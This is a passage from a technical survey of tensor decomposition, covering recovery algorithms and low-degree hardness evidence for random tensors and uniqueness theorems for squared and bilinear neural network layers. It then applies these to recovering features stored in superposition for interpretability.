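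*Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* (2015), by Hopkins, Schramm, Shi and Steurer, had earlier replaced the relaxation with explicit matrices. Its method handles ranks up to about n^(4/3), or 10,000 at n = 1,000, in less time than the square of the number of tensor entries. It computes the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose term for each pair (i,j) has a random coefficient. For i ≠ j these coefficients are about √r/n in size, and the resulting noise has norm r^(3/2)/n². Ding and colleagues noticed that the coefficients are larger than necessary. Replacing them with ⟨aᵢ,aⱼ⟩, which is only about 1/√n, reduces the noise to r/n^(3/2). Apart from the diagonal terms, this gives the same matrix M that Ge and Ma used.

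However, M alone does not separate the components. Multiplying an order-four tensor by random weights along two of its indices leaves an n×n matrix, which cannot have more than n eigenvectors with different eigenvalues. Ding and colleagues therefore build a tensor of order six from four copies of T. They sum over one index of each outer copy together with one index of the central copy:

S = Σ T(p,q,s) · T(p,·,·) ⊗ T(q,·,·) ⊗ T(s,·,·),

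where the sum runs over p, q and s, and the dots mark the six free indices. In terms of the components, S is the sum of

⟨aᵢ,aⱼ⟩ ⟨aᵢ,aₖ⟩ ⟨aᵢ,aₗ⟩ · aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aₖ⊗aₖ⊗aₗ⊗aₗ

over all i, j, k and l. When all four are equal, the inner products are 1 and the term is the product of six copies of aᵢ. The remaining terms are noise, and Ding and colleagues prove that their total norm is again about r/n^(3/2). The rest of the algorithm then works as follows.

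1. Flatten S into an n³×n³ matrix and keep only its r leading eigenvectors. Then reduce any singular values that are too large in two other flattenings.
2. Multiply by random weights along two indices. This leaves an n²×n² matrix, which has room for more than n components. Its leading eigenvectors are close to aᵢ⊗aᵢ for a constant fraction of the components.
3. Use these approximations as starting vectors for power iteration, which needs exactly such a start.
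4. Subtract the components found and repeat.

The algorithm recovers all components with an error of about √r/n, in time about n^6.05. At n = 1,000 this is around 10¹⁸ operations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is 69 orders of magnitude below the estimate for the sum-of-squares algorithm.

### The gap between uniqueness and recovery

| Threshold at order three | At n = 1,000 | What kind of number it is |
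|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous diagonalization, n | 1,000 | Theorem for generic components |
| Koiran, 4n/3 | 1,333 | Theorem for generic components |
| Sivan, 3n/2 − 1 | 1,499 | Theorem for generic components |
| Kothari and colleagues, 2n | 2,000 | Asymptotic theorem for generic components |
| Random components, n^(3/2) | 31,623 | Asymptotic theorem, without constants and logarithmic factors |
| Ceiling for terms a⊗a⊗a | 167,167 | Parameter count |
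| Ceiling for terms a⊗b⊗c | 333,555 | Parameter count |

The first three entries are guarantees at this size, but the fourth applies only to much larger tensors. The fifth is even less definite, because the theorems divide n^(3/2) by an unspecified power of log n. Dividing by (ln n)², which is about 48, would bring the entry below 1,000. Uniqueness is proved for numbers of components almost up to both parameter counts. The algorithms for random components apply to terms a⊗a⊗a, so the relevant limit for them is 167,167.

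Two gaps remain at order three. The first is between random and generic components: algorithms can recover random components at ranks near n^(3/2), but are guaranteed to recover generic ones only up to a constant times n. The second is between ranks n^(3/2) and n², where the tensor determines its components but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds them, even when they are random. The first gap does not exist at order four, where algorithms for random and smoothed components both reach ranks of order n².

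### A lower bound for low-degree polynomials

In *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, Wein (2022) gave the first evidence that the gap between n^(3/2) and n² is a real computational barrier. He studied algorithms whose output is a polynomial of degree at most D in the entries of the tensor. Many standard methods approximately fit this description. For example, multiplying a vector by a matrix about log n times gives an approximation to the matrix's leading eigenvector, and the result is a polynomial of that degree in the matrix entries.

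Such a polynomial needs a definite target, but the components of T have no natural order. Wein therefore makes one of them slightly larger and asks for that one:

T = (1 + δ) a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + a₂⊗a₂⊗a₂ + … + aᵣ⊗aᵣ⊗aᵣ,

where every entry of every component is +1 or −1 at random. The polynomial has to estimate the first entry of a₁. Always answering zero gives a mean squared error of 1.

Wein's theorem covers tensors of any fixed order k ≥ 3, with small adjustments for even k. Let r grow like n^α.

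- If α < k/2, some polynomial of degree proportional to log n has an error that tends to 0.
- If α > k/2, the error of every polynomial of degree up to n^c tends to 1, for some constant c > 0.

For order-three tensors, the threshold for low-degree polynomials is n^(3/2) components, the same as for the best algorithms. The polynomial that succeeds below this threshold multiplies about log n copies of T in a pattern given by a highly connected graph. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), Wein's survey of the method, explains that such positive results matter because if low-degree polynomials also failed in the easy range, their failure in the hard range would be weak evidence of hardness.

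Most proofs that recovering a hidden structure is hard show that even detecting it is hard. This doesn't work here, because detecting that a tensor has low rank is easy far above n^(3/2). Consider the product

T(1,2,3) · T(1,4,5) · T(2,4,6) · T(3,5,6),

in which each of the six indices appears twice. When all four factors come from the same component, its entries pair up into squares and the product is 1. The average is therefore about r, whereas for a tensor of independent Gaussian noise it is zero. A single product is about r² in size, but there are roughly n⁶ products of this shape. Their sum has mean r·n⁶ and random fluctuations of about r²·n³, so the test works while r is well below n³. De and Kunisky (2026), in *Statistical-to-computational gaps in central limit theorems for high-dimensional tensors*, proved for Gaussian components that this is the exact limit. Well above n³, no test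 of any kind can distinguish the off-diagonal entries of the tensor from noise.

Wein therefore had to bound recovery directly. He rewrites a polynomial in the entries of T as a polynomial in the entries of the components, which are independent random signs. Products of different sets of signs are uncorrelated, so the average size of the polynomial is easy to read from its new coefficients. The hard part is getting from these back to the original coefficients. Write a(2,7) for the second entry of component 7. The product

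a(2,7) a(3,7) a(4,7) · a(2,8) a(3,8) a(5,8)

can come only from T(2,3,4)·T(2,3,5), if one considers products of at most two entries. Its coefficient therefore determines the coefficient of T(2,3,4)·T(2,3,5). Working down from the highest degree in this way recovers all the original coefficients, and this limits how strongly any low-degree polynomial can correlate with the first entry of a₁.

### Why the bound is evidence and not a proof

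The theorem rules out one class of algorithms for a modified problem, in which the goal is to find the largest component. An algorithm that could decompose tensors with arbitrary weights between 1 and 1 + δ would also solve Wein's problem, so if that problem is hard, decomposing these tensors is hard too. This would not formally imply that decomposition is hard when all terms have equal weight. Wein suggests that one could cover this case by showing that it is hard to distinguish random tensors of rank r and r + 1.

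Wein's version also has a trivial solution when the tensor is exact. With δ = 0.1, the entry T(1,1,1) is ±1.1 plus an integer, so its fractional part reveals the sign, which is the first entry of a₁. Wein credits Bruce Hajek with this observation. The method works at any rank, even where the theorem shows that low-degree polynomials fail. It stops working when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation well above 1 is added to every entry, while Wein believes that his polynomial still works with noise up to about n^(3/4), or 178 at n = 1,000. He concludes that the lower bound is evidence of hardness only for noisy tensors.

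Exact algebraic methods can beat low-degree polynomials in other problems too. Gaussian elimination quickly distinguishes a solvable system of linear equations over the field with two elements from a random one, while low-degree polynomials fail completely. But Gaussian elimination also fails if even a small fraction of the equations are wrong. Researchers long regarded such brittle methods as the main exceptions. Samuel Hopkins made this precise for detection problems by conjecturing that, with enough symmetry and a small amount of random noise, no efficient algorithm succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail.

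The conjecture is false. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, found a counterexample with a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, and Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, found one with a linear-time algorithm. Mao builds random graphs from an error-correcting code so that any small set of edges looks like independent coin flips. Multiplying rows of the adjacency matrix together and computing a rank still reveals the code, even after noise has changed a small constant fraction of the edges. The construction extends to symmetric tensors of any order.

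*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) describes a natural problem with the same property. The task is to detect a hidden subspace that contains an unusually large share of the data points. The paper gives a simple algorithm that tolerates noise, although low-degree polynomials fail up to degree n^c for some constant c > 0.

None of these algorithms decomposes random tensors, and nobody has found a comparable hidden structure in such tensors. Low-degree bounds still match the best known algorithms for many problems, such as finding a planted clique, a large group of mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph. Buhai and colleagues still regard these bounds as evidence of hardness but call for more care in using them. For random tensors with noise, n^(3/2) remains the best guess at the true limit. The evidence is much weaker for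 exact tensors, because the brittle methods are also available.

The lower bound is also asymptotic. At order three, the explicit form of Wein's theorem requires r to be at least 513·D⁷·n^(3/2). Even for polynomials of degree one (D = 1), this minimum is about 16 million at n = 1,000, far above the ranks at which decompositions are unique. The theorem applies to ranks below the symmetric ceiling only when n exceeds nine million.

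## How does a polynomial layer become a tensor, and which uniqueness theorem covers it?

Some neural networks contain layers that compute polynomials, and the weights of such a layer form a tensor decomposition. If that decomposition is unique, the layer's outputs determine its hidden parts; otherwise, a layer with quite different parts can compute the same function.

A standard layer multiplies its input x by a matrix, applies a fixed function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce the output. The intermediate numbers are the *hidden units*, and their number r is the *hidden width*. The usual choices for the fixed function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are not polynomials. With squaring instead, the output is

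y = p₁⟨u₁,x⟩² + p₂⟨u₂,x⟩² + … + pᵣ⟨uᵣ,x⟩²,

where uᵢ holds the weights from the input to unit i, and pᵢ the weights from unit i to the output. Since ⟨u,x⟩² is the sum of uⱼuₖxⱼxₖ over all j and k, output number o is the sum of T(o,j,k)xⱼxₖ, with

T = p₁⊗u₁⊗u₁ + p₂⊗u₂⊗u₂ + … + pᵣ⊗uᵣ⊗uᵣ.

A layer with n inputs and m outputs therefore gives an m×n×n tensor with one CP term per hidden unit.

The earlier tensor, from which simultaneous diagonalization could not recover three vectors in the plane, represents a layer of this kind. Its outputs are 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂². Three hidden units with input weights (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) compute these outputs. Two hidden units with input weights in the directions (1, 0.38) and (1, 2.62) compute them too, so nobody could tell from the outputs which layer produced them.

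A *bilinear layer* is slightly more general. Each hidden unit multiplies two different linear functions of the input:

y = p₁⟨w₁,x⟩⟨v₁,x⟩ + … + pᵣ⟨wᵣ,x⟩⟨vᵣ,x⟩.

If w = v in every unit, this is a squared layer.

People train such layers so that they can study the weights with linear algebra, without running the network on any data. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for them. Performance seems to suffer only slightly. In earlier tests, bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current language models. Pearce and colleagues found equal loss for equal training time and marginally worse loss for equal data.

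In 2026, tests on language models with about 500 million parameters showed almost no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. A version that also replaced the softmax in attention with a polynomial needed about 4% more training batches to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in tuning and software, the experimenter estimated that this version could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than the standard design. In smaller models the polynomial versions did much worse, possibly because the settings had been tuned for standard attention.

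### The function determines only the symmetric part

Write fₒ for output number o, and eⱼ for the input that has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. For a squared layer,

T(o,j,k) = ½[fₒ(eⱼ + eₖ) − fₒ(eⱼ) − fₒ(eₖ)],

so one can read the whole tensor off the layer's outputs at n(n+1)/2 inputs. At n = 512 that is 131,328 inputs.

For a bilinear layer, the same formula returns the average of p⊗w⊗v and p⊗v⊗w, summed over the units, rather than the sum of the terms p⊗w⊗v. The difference between these two arrays is antisymmetric in its last two indices. It contributes nothing to the output, because its entries at (j,k) and (k,j) have opposite signs and both multiply xⱼxₖ. For example, swapping w and v in one unit changes the array p⊗w⊗v but not the function.

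*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extends this to polynomial networks of any degree. Two such networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor, exactly when their symmetrised tensors agree up to that factor. To include biases, one appends a constant 1 to the input, which turns a layer with 512 inputs and biases into one with 513 inputs and no biases.

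If m = n, the array Σ pᵢ⊗wᵢ⊗vᵢ is an ordinary n×n×n tensor, and Kruskal's theorem could show that its decomposition is unique. That result would be of little use because it covers only this array, and infinitely many other arrays compute the same function.

### A single quadratic output

If a squared layer has only one output, its tensor is a symmetric matrix Q, and the function is xᵀQx. The rotation problem then applies as soon as Q has rank two, even if two units have output weights of opposite sign. For example, if s and t are the values of two linear functions of the input, then

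s² − t² = (1.25s + 0.75t)² − (0.75s + 1.25t)².

If Q has rank two or more, one can replace two of its squares with two others without changing Q, so a single quadratic output determines its hidden units only when there is just one. Accordingly, *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) lists squared layers with one output, n ≥ 3 inputs and between 2 and n − 1 hidden units as defective. With n or more hidden units, the layer can compute every quadratic function, but its output still doesn't determine the units.

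Bilinear units with a single output do only slightly better. One unit on its own is unique, because a polynomial factors in only one way, up to constants. Two units are not: for any four linear functions a, b, c and d,

ab + cd = a(b + c) + c(d − a).

Pearce and colleagues analyse one output direction at a time by computing the eigenvectors of Q. This gives a definite answer when the eigenvalues are distinct, but only because it requires the vectors to be perpendicular. For the output 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², which is x₁² + (x₁+x₂)², the eigenvectors are roughly (1.62, 1) and (1, −1.62). Neither matches the units x₁ and x₁ + x₂. The method also finds at most n eigenvectors, however many hidden units feed into the output. The eigenvectors are an exact and often convenient description of what the output computes, but they aren't evidence about which units or features produce it.

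A second output changes this, just as a second slice did for matrices. With two outputs, simultaneous diagonalization recovers up to n squared units for almost all weights, so analysing the outputs jointly gives information that neither gives alone.

### Bilinear units as blocks

With several outputs, each bilinear unit contributes p⊗S, where S = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ). The symmetric matrix S has rank two unless w and v are parallel. For the product x₁x₂, S has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in both off-diagonal entries.

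One can always write p⊗S as two CP terms, since

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

But the two terms share the output vector p, which is when the rotation problem arises. For any nonzero number c, the product x₁x₂ also equals ¼(cx₁ + x₂/c)² − ¼(cx₁ − x₂/c)². So the CP decomposition of a bilinear layer is never unique, apart from degenerate cases, and a CP algorithm would return pairs of squares that depend on its starting point.

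The natural parts are the blocks p⊗S. Each spans one dimension along the output index and two along each input index, so it is called a *(1,2,2)-block*, and the decomposition is also called "LL1". A block is as informative as a CP term would be, because factoring S recovers w and v up to order and scale. Every symmetric matrix of rank two factors this way over the complex numbers, but some do not over the real numbers. For example, x₁² + x₂² is a sum of two squared units with equal output vectors, but no single real bilinear unit computes it.

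In a 2026 forum discussion, a tensor-network researcher preferred the LL1 form to CP for these layers. He argued that components that write to the same output direction belong together, however complicated their dependence on the input. This would also merge several bilinear units with the same p into one larger block. Given the identity for ab + cd, merging them is the only option that the function supports.

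Lieven De Lathauwer introduced block decompositions in 2008 and proved the first uniqueness theorems for them. The simplest case follows from simultaneous diagonalization.

1. Combine the outputs with two sets of random weights. This gives two n×n matrices, A and B, which are different combinations of the same matrices S₁, …, Sᵣ.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of AB⁺. If the 2r vectors w₁, v₁, …, wᵣ, vᵣ are linearly independent, each unit produces one eigenvalue with multiplicity two, and the corresponding eigenvectors span the plane of wᵢ and vᵢ.
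3. If no two output vectors are parallel, the eigenvalues of different units differ, so the planes are separate. Linear equations then give the blocks, and factoring gives the units.

The first condition limits the method to n/2 units, or 256 at width 512. Koiran and Oliveira's theorem about terms with a shared third vector covers the same case. Domanov and De Lathauwer later proved uniqueness for almost every sum of up to 512 blocks of this size in a 512×512×512 tensor, but their result allows the blocks to have nonsymmetric matrices. Bilinear layers always give symmetric matrices, so extending the result to them would need a separate proof.

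### Kruskal's condition for squared layers

*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that raise each hidden unit to a power d. It counts every weight matrix as a layer, so it calls a single squared layer a "two-layer" network. A two-layer network with power d corresponds to a tensor of order d + 1, in which each term contains one copy of p and d copies of u.

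For a tensor of order k, Kruskal's theorem requires the k Kruskal ranks to add up to at least 2r + k − 1. Here this becomes

k_p + d·k_u ≥ 2r + d,

or, solved for the power,

d ≥ (2r − k_p)/(k_u − 1).

For almost all weights, k_p is the smaller of m and r, and k_u is the smaller of n and r. Substituting these values gives a condition that depends only on the widths.

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs that uses squares, the left side of the first inequality is 512 + 2·512 = 1,536 and the right side is 2r + 2, so the inequality holds for hidden widths up to 767. With cubes, the limit rises to 1,022. For squares, Sivan's algorithm can compute the units from the tensor in polynomial time up to the same width of 767.

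Usevich and colleagues also show when uniqueness fails. If two units have parallel input vectors, they can be merged into one. If a unit has a zero output vector, its input vector can be anything. More generally, if a layer with r units computes a function that r − 1 units could compute, then infinitely many layers with r units compute it, because one can add a unit with zero input weights and any output vector to the smaller layer. For squares, uniqueness also fails when two units have parallel output vectors, because the rotation problem returns. At higher powers, parallel output vectors are often harmless.

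These accidents have measure zero, but training could produce some of them. A trained layer with spare capacity might well contain redundant units. Its decomposition would then not be unique at the nominal width, although the decomposition of the smaller layer without those units might be.

### Beyond Kruskal at width 512

The format p⊗u⊗u is much older than polynomial networks. Psychometricians call it INDSCAL, short for "individual differences in multidimensional scaling", and use it to analyse one symmetric table of dissimilarities per person. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, improved on Kruskal's bound for it. If m = n and the layer has s more units than inputs, so that r = n + s, almost every decomposition is unique as long as

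n + s ≤ (n − 1 − s)².

At n = 512 the largest possible s is 479, which gives a hidden width of 991. For large n the bound approaches 2n.

Their result is much stronger when there are at least as many outputs as hidden units, allowing a hidden width of up to n(n−1)/2, or 130,816 for 512 inputs. The slices then span the space of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ, so one only has to find the rank-one matrices in that space, as in FOOBI.

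Most layers have fewer outputs than hidden units. A common design makes the hidden width four times the width of the input and output, which here means 2,048. That is more than twice what Domanov and De Lathauwer's bound allows. Parameter counting, on the other hand, leaves plenty of room:

- The tensor has 512·(512·513/2) = 67,239,936 independent entries.
- A squared unit has 512 + 512 − 1 = 1,023 parameters, so uniqueness is possible up to 65,728 units.
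- A bilinear unit has 512 + 512 + 512 − 2 = 1,534 parameters, so uniqueness is possible up to 43,833 units.

As with fully symmetric tensors, theorems about general tensors can't fill this gap, because tensors of this format have measure zero among general tensors. For general tensors of this size, almost every decomposition with up to nearly 87,495 terms is unique. The parameter count for the correct format shows that 80,000 hidden units in a squared layer are not unique, but applying the general theorem would suggest that they are.

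The theorems for partially symmetric tensors by Abo and colleagues and by Casarotti and Mella do not cover squared layers of this shape either.

*Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023) proves the theorem that does apply. Combined with Massarenti and Mella's earlier theorem, it gives uniqueness for almost every squared layer with up to 64,704 units. A hidden width of 2,048 is far below this limit.

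| Result, for 512 inputs and 512 outputs | Squared units | Bilinear units |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous diagonalization | 512 | 256 |
| Usevich and colleagues, from Kruskal | 767 | Does not apply |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | 991 | Does not apply |
| Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti | 64,704 | 42,298 |
| Parameter count | 65,728 | 43,833 |

### How symmetry under coordinate changes gives the bound

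The argument behind the fourth row also shows how the theorem extends to bilinear units. A format is non-defective at rank r if the tangent spaces at r random terms are independent. Let N be the dimension of one such tangent space.

We add random terms one at a time and track how much the span of their tangent spaces overlaps with the tangent space at one further random term. At first there is no overlap. Suppose that there is some overlap and that adding another term does not increase it. Then replacing one of the terms with a new one does not change the overlap either, and we can replace them all this way. The same overlap therefore lies in the span of the tangent spaces for almost every choice of terms.

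The tensors that lie in every one of these spans form a subspace. A linear change of coordinates for the inputs or the outputs turns units into other units, so it maps this subspace to itself. The only subspaces that all such changes preserve are zero and the space of all m×n×n tensors that are symmetric in the last two indices. Our subspace isn't zero, so it is the whole space, and the tangent spaces already span it.

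Once the tangent spaces begin to overlap, the overlap grows with each added term until they fill the whole space. The overlap cannot exceed N, so this takes at most N steps. The parameter count lies between the first overlap and the last step, so the format is non-defective up to at least the parameter count minus N. For squares this bound is 65,728 − 1,023 = 64,705, and going from non-defectivity to uniqueness lowers it by one.

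The same argument applies to bilinear layers, which Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti do not discuss, because a change of coordinates turns any bilinear unit into another bilinear unit. N is now 1,534, so the bilinear format is non-defective up to 42,299 units.

To get uniqueness, one must also check that the tangent space changes from unit to unit. At the unit p⊗wv, where wv is short for the product of the two linear functions, the tangent space consists of all sums

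q⊗wv + p⊗(wa + vb),

where q is any output vector and a and b are any linear functions. Mix the outputs with weights perpendicular to p, and only multiples of wv remain. With any other weights, a much larger space remains. The tangent space thus reveals first p and then wv, so different units have different tangent spaces. This check fails for a single output, where every combination of wa and vb stays the same if one replaces w and v by two other functions that span the same plane.

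Almost every bilinear layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and at most 42,298 hidden units can therefore be written as a sum of that many bilinear units in only one way. Any other bilinear layer with the same number of units that computes the same function has the same units, except that they may be reordered, their vectors may be rescaled, and w and v may be swapped.

This may not hold for a given trained layer, because training does not choose weights at random. Lovitz and Petrov's condition can certify uniqueness for particular squared layers, but only up to 767 units. A hidden width of 2,048, four times the side length, exceeds both that limit and the range of every algorithm with a guarantee for generic components.

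### Networks with several layers

Stacking polynomial layers feeds the hidden units of one layer into the next, which gives polynomials of higher degree. Usevich and colleagues prove that uniqueness for the whole stack reduces to uniqueness for pairs of neighbouring weight matrices. Their theorem concerns *finite identifiability*, which means that for almost all weights, only finitely many other choices of weights compute the same function, not counting those that only reorder or rescale units.

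In the theorem, each hidden layer forms a shallow network with the weight matrices before and after it, taking the smallest width anywhere earlier in the deep network as its number of inputs. If every such shallow network is finitely identifiable, so is the deep one.

The proof uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the coefficients of the output polynomials. The network is finitely identifiable if the Jacobian has the largest rank possible given the freedom to rescale units. As with the tangency test, it is enough to find one choice of weights that achieves this rank. Usevich and colleagues construct one layer by layer, choosing weights that keep the outputs of the early layers simple, so that the last pair of weight matrices behaves like a shallow network.

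With Kruskal's condition for the pairs, this shows that squared networks are finitely identifiable whenever the widths never increase from one layer to the next and there are at least two outputs. This settled a conjecture. Stronger theorems for the pairs give stronger results for deep networks. For example, a squared network with 512 inputs, several hidden layers of width 2,048, and 512 outputs is finitely identifiable. Its last hidden layer gives a shallow network with widths 512, 2,048 and 512, which the theorem of Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti covers. Each earlier hidden layer gives widths 512, 2,048 and 2,048, so there are as many outputs as hidden units and Domanov and De Lathauwer's bound of 130,816 applies. Kruskal's condition would allow at most 767 units in the last hidden layer.

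The layers of a language model do not quite fit this description. Each layer returns to width 512 before the next one expands, so multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of the next gives a 2,048×2,048 matrix of rank at most 512. Such matrices have measure zero among all matrices of that size. Language models also add each layer's input to its output and have attention between the layers. The theorem of Usevich and colleagues does not cover any of these features, or bilinear units.

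Finite identifiability also leaves room for a few genuinely different networks with the same function, and for special weights these do exist even when every pair is unique. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two outputs,

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)².

One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and the difference of the results, and squares those. Another starts by squaring x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Half the sum of these squares is x₁² + x₂², and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. It squares both and uses

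(x₁² − x₂²)² = (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)²

to compute the second output. The first hidden layers of the two networks have no direction in common, yet each pair of neighbouring weight matrices in either network is unique on its own.

Usevich and colleagues conjecture that, for almost all weights, this does not happen. If they are right, the conditions of their theorem imply full uniqueness. Massarenti and Mella have proved full uniqueness for networks with at least two outputs if the power in each hidden layer of width w is at least 2w − 1. A hidden layer with two units therefore needs a power of at least 3, and one with 512 units needs at least 1,023, so the conjecture remains open for deep networks that use squares.

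## Could features stored in superposition be recovered this way?

Researchers often describe the inside of a neural network in terms of *features*, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". They usually assume that the network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the features are in *superposition*. These directions resemble the components of an overcomplete tensor, so uniqueness theorems might help researchers find them.

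In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave what they believed was the first clear demonstration that trained networks store features in superposition. Their toy model compresses a list x of feature values to a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructs the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by feature importance.

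How a model stores five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. If they are usually all active, the model stores the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and drops the other three. As features become sparser, such models begin to store extra ones, first in *antipodal pairs*, where two features point in opposite directions, and at higher sparsity in other shapes, including a regular pentagon that holds all five features.

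The pentagon works because of the ReLU. Suppose the directions have length one and a single feature is active with value 1. Then Wᵀh is 1 at that feature, 0.31 at its two neighbours and −0.81 at the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero but also reduces the correct value to 0.69. If two features are active at once, interference can remain after the bias and ReLU, so the arrangement helps only when that is rare.

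Much of the theory of superposition concerns how well one can read off feature values when the directions are known. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) treat finding unknown directions as a separate problem in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They point out that a good reconstruction of the activations does not by itself identify the directions.

### The argument for recovery

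Suppose that a layer reads each feature along a direction uᵢ, raises the result to the power d, and writes it to an output direction pᵢ. The layer computes Σ pᵢ⟨uᵢ,x⟩^d, and this function determines the tensor Σ pᵢ⊗uᵢ⊗…⊗uᵢ. If d is high enough, the tensor's decomposition into these terms can be unique even when there are more features than dimensions. The weights would then determine the features without any data or the assumption that features are sparse.

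The pentagon shows how high the degree has to be. Suppose the five output directions are linearly independent, which is the most favourable case. Each power ⟨uᵢ,x⟩^d is then a weighted sum of the outputs, and all such sums together form the span of the five powers. Any other decomposition must use powers whose span contains this span.

- At degree 2, the polynomials in two variables form a space of only three dimensions. Three squares in different directions span it, so the tensor has rank at most three, and the five features are not its shortest decomposition.
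- At degree 4, the space has five dimensions. Five fourth powers with different directions are always linearly independent, so the tensor has rank five. But they span the space of all quartics, and any other five directions would do just as well.
- At degree 5, the space has six dimensions and the five powers span only five of them. Six fifth powers with different directions are linearly independent, so the span cannot contain a sixth. The only fifth powers in it are the five true ones and their multiples, and the decomposition is unique.

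Sylvester's method then finds the directions. Write a quintic in terms of its scaled coefficients a₀, …, a₅, with the first corner of the pentagon at (1,0). All five outputs satisfy the single linear equation

5a₁ − 10a₃ + a₅ = 0.

For a fifth power (αx + βy)⁵, this becomes β(5α⁴ − 10α²β² + β⁴) = 0, and its solutions are the five directions of the pentagon.

The condition that Usevich and colleagues derive from Kruskal's theorem gives the same threshold, since (2·5 − 5)/(2 − 1) = 5. With only one output it requires degree 9, and degree 5 is indeed too low in that case. The sum of the five fifth powers equals

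(5/32)·[(x+iy)⁵ + (x−iy)⁵],

which has only two terms over the complex numbers.

Elhage and colleagues also found other regular shapes in trained models. One can work out the required degree for each, again with independent outputs. (A square antiprism is like a cube whose top face has turned by 45 degrees.)

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Lowest degree with a unique decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
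| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The pentagon needs a high degree because its five features lie in only two dimensions. In higher-dimensional spaces, squaring is usually enough. For example, with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, almost every squared layer with up to 64,704 hidden units has a unique decomposition.

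The argument does not depend on polynomials. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature more broadly, as any function σ(⟨v,x⟩) that varies only along one direction v. It gives an algorithm that recovers the directions in a sum of such functions, even when there are more directions than dimensions. The algorithm must be able to choose inputs and obtain noisy values of the sum at them, and the features must satisfy some nondegeneracy conditions. The functions σ can differ from one feature to the next, and their form can be unknown.

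### More features than hidden units

The main difficulty is that the shortest decomposition of a layer's tensor cannot have more terms than the layer has hidden units. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write a bilinear layer as a sum over its r hidden units, so it has at most r blocks, and a squared layer likewise has rank at most r. More than r features therefore cannot form the shortest decomposition, and longer ones come in infinite families. A uniqueness theorem would then concern the hidden units, which are already visible in the weights. This limit is an inference from the form of the tensor, not a published theorem. It also applies to the broader definition of a feature, because a ReLU layer with r units is a sum of r functions that each vary along one direction.

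The limit matters because the superposition hypothesis often concerns this case. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks may approximate much larger networks that have a separate neuron for every feature.

Researchers disagree about whether small networks learn to compute this way. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 hidden ReLU units trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a baseline that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like evidence that it was computing more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the advantage to an unintended linear mixing of the inputs, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without the mixing. With squared error, the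 network again handled only half of the inputs. When they penalised large errors more heavily, it spread the error evenly over all 100. With a fourth-power loss, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features.

If a polynomial layer used a code like this, decomposing its tensor would return units that each mix about a dozen features. The layer would approximate the 100 intended functions only on sparse inputs, but its tensor describes what it computes on every input, including dense ones that never occur in training and on which the approximation fails. Superposition is possible because most combinations of features hardly ever occur, and tensor uniqueness results don't use this fact.

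The argument fares better when the number of features lies between the number of dimensions and the number of hidden units. With 512 dimensions and the common hidden width of 2,048, that leaves considerable room. If every unit computes one feature, one can read the features directly from the weights, and a decomposition adds nothing. It becomes useful when a layer has spare units that obscure a simpler function. Take two outputs, x₁² and x₂², and three hidden units that compute

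(x₁+x₂)², (x₁−x₂)² and x₁².

The second output is half the sum of the first two units, minus the third. None of the units computes the feature x₂², but decomposing the tensor recovers it, because the tensor has rank two and its only decomposition with two terms consists of x₁² and x₂².

### Features that merge

Some features cannot be told apart even when there are enough hidden units. If two squared features share an output direction, the rotation problem applies and the layer's function determines only the plane they span. Cubing the features instead of squaring them would make them distinguishable. Generic weights never give two features the same output direction, but training might. In a language model, for example, the same word can follow two unrelated contexts, which could lead two features to share an output direction.

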